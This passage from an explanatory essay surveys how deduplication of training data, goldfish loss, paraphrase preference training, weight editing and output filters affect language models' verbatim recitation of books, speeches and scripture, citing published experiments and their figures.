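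This pattern is good for removing boilerplate such as cookie notices, but the same rule applies to Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. The speech has about 270 words, so a full copy is well over the 50-token minimum. Its first sentence has only 30 words, or about 40 tokens, so pages that quote only that sentence would keep it. A model could train on "Four score and seven years ago" thousands of times but hardly ever see the rest of the speech.

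### When the remaining pages are worse

Removing whole pages can lower the average quality of a dataset, although it doesn't damage the pages that remain. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports this effect in FineWeb, a large public dataset built from 96 web crawls. Its developers at first removed near-duplicates across all the crawls, working from the newest to the oldest. Models trained on the result scored little better than models trained without deduplication.

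To find out why, the developers looked at a 2013 crawl from which deduplication had removed about 90 per cent of the text. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that remained and another on 171 billion tokens from the removed part, after deduplicating that part by itself. The model trained on the removed text did better. The text that deduplication had kept contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

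A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years and turn up in many crawls, while a junk page may appear only once. Deduplicating old crawls against newer ones removes the good pages from the old crawls and leaves the junk. A newer crawl still has a copy of the good text, but that text becomes a smaller share of the whole.

FineWeb's developers therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, which gave better scores. They also tried four lighter ways of removing repeats across crawls, but all four lowered the scores. One kept a single copy of every repeated line, which removed 77.8 per cent of the tokens. Another kept a single copy of every repeated run of three lines, which removed 80.9 per cent.

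These results seem to contradict Meta's, perhaps because FineWeb's rule was stricter. Meta allowed several copies of a line in every 30 million pages, while FineWeb's experiment allowed one in the entire dataset. Moderate line deduplication may remove mostly boilerplate, while a stricter rule may start to destroy ordinary pages.

FineWeb's method has a cost that its tests could hardly show. A page that appears in every crawl can stay in the dataset 96 times. The developers trained their test models on 350 billion tokens drawn at random from about 20 trillion, so a model would typically have trained on such a page only once or twice:

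96 × 350 billion ÷ 20 trillion = 1.7

Training on the full dataset would include all 96 copies, so repetition that looks harmless in a small test could lead to memorisation in a full-sized model.

Whole-document removal can also delete texts that aren't duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that when documents were compared by their embeddings instead of their wording, 37.5 per cent of the matches with a similarity between 0.99 and 1 were false. Combining several comparisons for each document reduced this to 28 per cent. One embedding model was heavily biased towards the beginnings of documents, which would be a problem for books that share a long preface or copyright page.

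The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more cautious method. The developers removed exact copies, used MinHash to find possible near-duplicates, and then checked the matches by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other. They did this across all their sources together, so they could match a book with a web page that reproduces all of it. But they skipped the full check for some very long documents to save computation, and they accepted some false matches. Books are among the longest documents, so they may be more likely than web pages to go without that check.

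### Keeping one copy and repeating it

Some developers now keep one copy of each document, record how many duplicates it had, and use that number to decide how many times to repeat it in training. This is called rehydration. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an earlier version by Tang and colleagues, who repeated a document three times if it had a few duplicates and up to ten times if it had more than 1,000.

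FineWeb2 found that the most-duplicated documents tend to be poor, as do documents that occur only once. Its quality filters removed more of both kinds than of those in between. The documents were therefore grouped by number of copies and weighted by how many the filters removed. The group that lost the fewest was repeated ten times, the highest weight, and groups that lost more than average got no extra repeats. The paper reports a strong improvement in scores with "little downside".

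*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a collection of European Portuguese web pages. Its developers similarly gave more weight to documents with more duplicates, but capped the weight for very large groups of duplicates because these are often spam.

Rehydration keeps every document whole and lets the developer control how much of the data each one makes up. However, training on one document ten times is the same as training on ten exact copies, so the repeats make memorisation more likely. If a developer rehydrated a collection of books, a novel with dozens of editions could get several times the weight of an obscure one, and the model might well recite famous books more often.

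### Choosing how much to cut

The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes how the developers of a Chinese model with 7 billion weights tried to weigh the benefits of deleting repeated paragraphs against the damage to the remaining text. They grouped identical paragraphs from different web pages and deleted between 10 and 50 per cent of each group. Test scores rose steadily as the share deleted went from 10 to 30 per cent, then fell slightly at 50 per cent. The developers concluded that variety matters more than coherence and chose to delete 30 per cent.

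The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because deleting more text simultaneously makes the data more varied, breaks more pages and leaves less text. The fall at 50 per cent could come from the gaps in the pages or from the smaller dataset. A cleaner test would delete the same amount of text in two ways, once as whole pages and once as scattered paragraphs.

The developers also reduced the number of repeated sentences. If a sentence occurred N times, they kept √N copies, so they would keep ten copies of a sentence that occurred 100 times.

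Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, designed a rule that also takes length into account. They split pages into sentences and lines and counted how often each one occurred in the whole dataset. Even after MinHash, lines that occurred more than once made up nearly half of the text. The most frequent were mainly menus, advertisements and legal notices. Those that occurred only a few times included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and passages shared by different versions of a text. For a piece of text of L characters that occurs C times, the rule is

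base = C × 0.97^(C − 1)

copies kept = 1 + (base − 1) × (1 − L ÷ 512), rounded up

If a sentence of 200 characters occurs five times, the base is 4.43 and the second line gives 3.09, so the program keeps four copies. If it occurs 500 times, the program keeps one. The program also keeps only one copy of any text of 512 characters or more, however rare it is. To avoid breaking up pages for little gain, the program cuts text only if it would remove at least 100 characters in a row.

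The researchers compared this rule with others on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. They trained models with 30 billion weights on about 295 billion tokens each. The table shows the average score on eight tests and the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average score | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 | 25.87 |
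| MinHash only | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 | 27.65 |
| MinHash, then suffix array on shards | 937 billion | 52.79 | 28.67 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each sentence or line | 800 billion | 52.14 | 24.32 |
| MinHash, then Wang and colleagues' rule | 905 billion | 52.90 | 28.14 |

The suffix array does nothing to avoid cutting small holes in the text, yet the new rule beat it by only 0.11 points, so avoiding them made almost no difference on these tests. Keeping only one copy of everything led to the lowest score on Natural Questions, more than three points below MinHash alone. This may be because strict cutting removes facts or makes them harder to learn, but the same data gave a much higher score on school mathematics, and a single training run can't show which differences would recur.

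### What the scores don't measure

In all these experiments, researchers judged the data mainly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Most of the questions are short. In HellaSwag, for example, a model picks the most likely continuation of a brief description. LAMBADA, which Penedo and colleagues used, comes closer to testing coherence because the model has to predict the last word of a passage, but the passage is only a few sentences long.

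Penedo and colleagues also measured how many bits their models needed to encode the Pile, which contains whole books. The models trained on cut text needed 1.05 or 1.06 bits per byte, compared with 1.07 for MinHash alone, so cutting web pages did not make the models worse at predicting the Pile as a whole. But this average could hide local damage. Even if each of the forty breaks in the example novel disrupted the next ten tokens, only 0.4 per cent of the remaining text would be affected.

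Deduplication by exact matching may favour misquotations over accurate quotations. Suppose a program deletes only matches of at least 50 tokens, and many pages quote the same 80 tokens of a speech correctly while one page gets the forty-first token wrong. The program can delete all the correct copies because they match each other. The faulty copy stays in the dataset because it matches the others for only 40 tokens before the error and 39 after it.

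Deduplication can also delete legal information that differs only in a number. Wang and colleagues, like CCNet's developers, replaced numbers with a placeholder before comparing texts, so that templates with different dates or prices would count as the same text. Two versions of a law that differ only in the size of a fine would also match, and the program might delete the current one. *CuraWeb* lists tax pages for different jurisdictions among its examples of redundant templates, but someone who wants to know a tax rate needs the number that differs.

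Deduplication is especially likely to affect scripture because many sites reproduce the same translations. Scripture also makes up much of the available text in some languages. In 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. FineWeb2's developers removed whole duplicate documents, but a pipeline that cut repeated verses could leave some of these languages with very little continuous text.

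None of this shows that deduplication makes current models quote badly. If a passage is missing from one copy of a book, a model might learn it from another. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel in order, although Meta had cut repeated lines from its web data. Either at least one copy of the novel stayed almost whole, or different copies lost different passages.

Cutting repeated spans greatly reduced memorised output in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and moderate cutting has often raised benchmark scores. Developers can reasonably argue that these benefits outweigh the gaps left in the text. That argument is convincing for menus, advertisements and cookie notices, but weaker for scripture, law and famous speeches, where the repeated words are the ones people want to get right. Settling the question would require training two models on the same data, one with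 the cuts and one without, and testing how well each completes well-known texts. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

For novels, developers can avoid most of the damage by choosing which copy to cut. Wang and colleagues' program keeps the copies with the lowest document numbers, so if a developer numbered the books before the web pages, the program would usually delete a quotation from a fan site and keep the original passage in the novel.

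## Can recitation be reduced without cutting the text?

Developers can make a model recite less without removing anything from its training data, but nobody appears to have shown that any method stops a large model from reciting the most widely copied books. Some methods change training so that the model memorises less. Others leave most of the memorised text in the weights and make the model less likely to output it.

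### Limiting how often a model trains on a book

The simplest method is to cap the number of times a model trains on each book. Xu and colleagues estimated how many repeats of an excerpt their models needed before they recited long stretches of it. The model with 1 billion weights needed about 64, the one with 3 billion about 32, and the one with 8 billion about 16. If the number keeps halving each time the model's size roughly triples, a model with 70 billion weights would need about four. Xu and colleagues suggest a cap of two or three.

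This probably overstates the risk for commercial models, because a few repeats are a much smaller share of 15 trillion tokens than of the 83 billion in the experiment. But the cap is also hard to enforce, because a developer can count epochs and the files in a book collection but not the poor scans and web excerpts that deduplication missed. Famous books have the most of these stray copies, so the cap controls their repetition least. It still prevents extra epochs from multiplying these copies.

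A cap on how many times each book is repeated in training would not affect quotations on web pages, so a model could still learn famous lines. The drawback is that the model would train less on books, which developers repeat because they consider them good text.

Xu and colleagues also propose moving sensitive text deeper into the context window. Their models could hardly recite excerpts placed there, even after 256 repeats and with prompts of up to 3,000 tokens. This keeps the text whole but only hides some of what the model has learned.

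### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Goldfish loss changes what a model learns from a passage instead of how often it trains on it. The loss is the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce, and it normally covers every token. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, left a fixed subset of tokens out of it:

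loss = −(1 ÷ n) × sum of log P(token | all preceding tokens)

The sum includes only the n tokens that count towards the loss. The model still processes the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. To recite the passage, it has to guess each omitted token from its general knowledge of English, and one wrong guess can make its output diverge from the text.

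Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 99.9 per cent, and each omitted one 95 per cent because English makes it easy to guess. If training omitted a third of the tokens, the chance of reciting 256 tokens drops from 77 per cent to about 1 per cent:

0.999²⁵⁶ = 77 per cent

0.999¹⁷¹ × 0.95⁸⁵ = 1 per cent

For 16 tokens, the chance drops only from 98 to 75 per cent, so a model could still give many short quotations.

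The program has to omit the same tokens every time a passage recurs. If it omitted a random quarter on each pass, only about one token in 64 would still be missing after three passes. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash of the preceding 13 tokens to decide whether to omit the next one. With a much shorter context, such as seven tokens, the model might never learn to complete "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power".

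Masking repeated spans, which RefinedWeb's developers tried, also leaves text out of the loss, but it requires finding the repeats first and then masks each one completely. Goldfish loss omits scattered tokens from every text, whether or not the text has a duplicate.

In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. With the ordinary loss, the model memorised 84 of them word for word. When they left a quarter of the tokens out of the loss, it memorised none. They got a similar result with the first chapter of a Harry Potter novel.

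They also trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. When they omitted a quarter or a third of the tokens, the model reproduced hardly more of these passages than a model that had never trained on them. With a quarter omitted, about 81 per cent of its attempts first went wrong at an omitted token.

Goldfish loss prevents only some memorisation. When Hans and colleagues tested which Wikipedia passages had been in the training data, they could still identify more than 60 per cent of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Goldfish loss also slows learning, because with a quarter of the tokens omitted, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Developers could limit the slowdown by applying goldfish loss only to books or other high-risk sources.

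Xu and colleagues omitted just 2 per cent of tokens, choosing them based on the preceding 50. After 128 repeats, their ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, on the scale where unrelated texts score about 0.18 and identical ones 1. The goldfish model of the same size stayed below 0.4. It did slightly better than the ordinary model on most benchmarks, while the goldfish model with 3 billion weights did slightly worse on most. These differences come from single training runs, so they may be chance.

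At a rate of 2 per cent, however, many short passages contain no omitted token at all:

0.98⁵⁰ = 36 per cent

More than a third of 50-token suffixes would therefore get no protection. A goldfish model could pass the standard extraction test on some of these even if it couldn't recite a page. Xu and colleagues scored 500-token continuations, which would contain about ten omitted tokens on average.

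### Goldfish loss in a 70-billion-weight model

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained two Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens each. They used the same 2 per cent rate, which left about 0.3 trillion tokens out of the loss.

The developers inserted excerpts from Project Gutenberg books into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted the finished models with 50 to 5,000 tokens and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. The similarity score stayed at about 0.18 for both models, however often an excerpt had appeared. The 70-billion-parameter model tended to repeat itself when it always picked the most likely token, which could have lowered the score artificially. The developers repeated the test with random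 sampling, which produced more varied text, and the score was still about 0.18.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from goldfish loss. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the inserted excerpts with ones the models had not trained on, but they did not compare Apertus with a model of the same size trained on the same data without goldfish loss. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 128 repeats made up about 180 times as large a share of the training data as they did in Apertus, so dilution may have prevented memorisation in Apertus.

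The length of the matches also points to dilution. If the 70-billion-weight model had memorised everything except the omitted tokens, it would typically have recited about 50 tokens before reaching one of them. Its longest exact match averaged only six or seven tokens, even after 128 repeats. It had apparently not memorised the surrounding tokens either. (Goldfish loss might also make those harder to memorise, but only a comparison model could settle this.)

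The models did recite some famous texts. Of 10,672 excerpts, 22 had a similarity score of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The web data contained many other copies of these works.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues trace the failure to small differences between copies. Whether a token counts depends on the exact 50 tokens before it, and a line break is a token too. The Gutenberg excerpts had a line break about every 21 tokens, while web copies often broke their lines in other places. The program therefore omitted different tokens from each version, and the model could learn from one version what it had missed in another. If the choices are independent, the share of tokens that the program omits from every version is

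two versions: 0.02² = 1 in 2,500

three versions: 0.02³ = 1 in 125,000

A novel of 100,000 tokens that appears in three differently formatted versions would have about one token missing from all of them. Goldfish loss is therefore weakest for the books models are most likely to memorise, and near-duplicates weaken it just as they weaken deduplication. Hans and colleagues recommend normalising minor formatting differences before computing the hash, which should help with line breaks but less with scanning errors.

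The same weakness may help preserve quotations, since the texts that got through include some of the most quoted in English. But a model that recites Shakespeare because the web has so many versions of the plays could recite a copyrighted bestseller for the same reason. Apertus is not evidence either way, because its developers used only openly available data and excluded websites that had opted out. They also didn't try to extract a whole book.

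### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Developers can also try to reduce recitation in a model that has already memorised text. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, train a model to prefer a paraphrase of a memorised passage to the passage itself:

1. They prompt the model with the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and keep the 16,000 passages whose next 32 tokens it reproduces best.
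2. Another model rewrites each passage in different words.
3. They train the first model to raise the probability of the paraphrase relative to the original.

The loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(paraphrase) ÷ P₀(paraphrase)) − log(P(original) ÷ P₀(original))])

P is the probability the model assigns during this training, and P₀ is the probability it assigned beforehand. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

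One variant adds an instruction to each pair, and the model learns to prefer the paraphrase when the instruction is "Copying: No" and the original when it is "Copying: Yes". Chen and colleagues also mixed in general examples of good and bad replies to preserve the model's other abilities.

The table shows their main results, in per cent. In the columns for book and web passages, a passage counts as reproduced if the longest sequence of tokens it shares with the model's continuation, in the same order, is more than half the passage's length. The creative writing column gives the share of 11-grams in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in the Pile. The last column gives the share of public-domain books and poems whose opening the model could quote, using the same more-than-half threshold. Tulu 3 8B is a chatbot built from Llama 3.1 8B.

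| Model | Book passages | Web passages | Creative writing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 33.4 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after ParaPO | 1.6 | 21.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning the book passages | 0.0 | 28.3 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.2 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B after the variant, copying allowed | 0.4 | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B after the variant, copying forbidden | 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |

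ParaPO cut the reproduction of book passages to about a tenth of its earlier level, although its training examples came from web pages. But it also removed nearly all of Llama's ability to quote. The model's scores fell from 58.0 to 53.5 on school mathematics and from 64.0 to 61.2 on general knowledge.

The variant avoids most of this damage when the instruction allows copying. When the instruction forbids it, the chatbot loses most of its quotations and gives worse answers to ordinary requests. A developer would therefore need a way to decide which instruction to use for each request.

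The variant suppresses memorised text without removing it, since changing the instruction brings the quotations back. Ordinary chatbot training seems to have a similar effect. Tulu continued far fewer book passages than Llama but was slightly better at quoting a named work on request. Part of the drop may be because chatbots tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

Later training can undo this kind of hiding. Xiong and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning led models to leak sensitive text they had memorised earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced long passages from books, although Cooper considers its headline measurements invalid. These experiments did not involve ParaPO, so how well it would withstand further training is unclear.

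Chen and colleagues tested ParaPO on models with at most 8 billion weights, using continuations of only 50 tokens from books. It might work less well on a larger model that has memorised whole books, such as Llama 3.1 70B.

### Unlearning and editing the weights

Unlearning trains a model to give a lower probability to a chosen list of texts. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it stopped the model from reproducing book passages, but the list was made up of the same passages used in the test. It made little difference to web passages and none to creative writing, and the model lost about a third of its quotations. To protect all books this way, a developer would have to put every one of them on the list.

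Weight editing targets smaller parts of the model. The layers of a language model contain units called neurons. When a neuron is active, it adds a list of numbers, its output vector, to the model's calculation, which raises the scores of some possible next tokens and lowers others. Some earlier methods switched off neurons that seemed responsible for a memorised passage, but this also removed everything else those neurons contributed.

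In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) leave the neurons on and change their output vectors. Suppose a model continues "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" with Austen's words. The method finds neurons that raise the score of the next word, "single", and alters their vectors to lower that score while changing the scores of other words as little as possible. It then looks for the next position in the passage where an edit should have the most effect for its size, and repeats until it has made a set number of edits.

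The researchers collected 634 passages whose next 20 tokens OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, could reproduce closely. They edited the model for one passage at a time and then made 21 attempts to recover the text. After at most five edits per passage, 24.45 per cent were still recoverable, compared with 32.02 per cent for an earlier editing method called REVS. With up to 20 edits, 2.05 per cent were recoverable. The results also depended on the number of attempts, since a single attempt that always picked the most likely token recovered only 14.51 per cent after five edits.

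Edits can also damage unrelated text. If an edit lowers the score of "single" in Austen's sentence, the model may also fail to predict that word in "a single ticket to Leeds". Five edits spoiled 19.31 per cent of such predictions and 20 edits spoiled 53.34 per cent, compared with 4.06 per cent for REVS. Edits would also impair legitimate quotation of the passage, because they are meant to suppress it.

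The damage grows when the edits accumulate. After the researchers edited OLMo for 50 passages, its scores on standard tests had fallen by at most 2.2 points. After 100 passages, one score had fallen by 14.8 points on average, and the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The order of the edits made a large difference. At 20 tokens each, 100 passages are a tiny part of a novel of 100,000 tokens:

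100 × 20 ÷ 100,000 = 2 per cent

REVS did much less damage after 100 passages, but it left 26.0 per cent of them recoverable, compared with 3.7 per cent for the new method. On the three other models in the study, REVS suppressed more passages than the new method. Hakimi and colleagues claim only to make the model less likely to output the underlying information, not to remove it. For now, weight editing looks more suitable for suppressing a leaked phone number than a book.

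### Refusals and filters

Refusals and filters act while someone is using the chatbot and don't remove a book from the weights. They are enough if the aim is to keep copied text from users, but they wouldn't help a company in a court that treats the model itself as a copy, as the Munich court did.

A filter doesn't reduce the model's abilities, because it leaves the weights unchanged. A filter that blocks every ten-word match will catch ordinary phrases and short quotations that the law allows, but one that blocks only matches of several hundred words will still let users get whole pages. A developer can leave the Gettysburg Address and other public-domain texts out of the filter's database, so that users can still get them in full.

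Exact matching has a more basic weakness, which is that it misses near-copies. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues, 2022) pointed this out early, using a filter called MemFree. The filter keeps a compact record of short token sequences from the training data. As the model writes, MemFree makes it choose a different token whenever the next one would complete a recorded sequence. This prevents any exact copy beyond a short length, but the model can still produce the passage with small changes in spelling, punctuation or wording.

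A filter that checked only for exact 50-token matches would let altered copies through. The results for *The Great Gatsby* suggest how many it could miss, since an exact test would have missed 37 per cent of the passages that the near-verbatim method could extract from Llama 2 70B. A better filter would count edits, as researchers now do when they measure near-verbatim memorisation, but this requires more computation and could block more text that was not copied.

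Other methods change the model's probabilities as it writes, instead of comparing its output with a list. Hakimi and colleagues mention TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of some common words, such as "the" and "of", from a smaller model. They also mention Anchored Decoding, a 2026 method that keeps the output close to what a second model, trained on permissively licensed text, would write. Both require running another model alongside the main one.

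Of these methods, only refusals and filters have been tested on whole books. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, safeguards greatly limited recitation by GPT-4.1 but failed on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Commercial developers disclose only some of the measures they use. OpenAI instructs its models in published rules to respect creators' intellectual property, and has also installed a filter to block copied text. Meta's papers on Llama 1 and Llama 3 describe deduplication. Neither the rules nor the papers mention goldfish loss, paraphrase training or weight editing.
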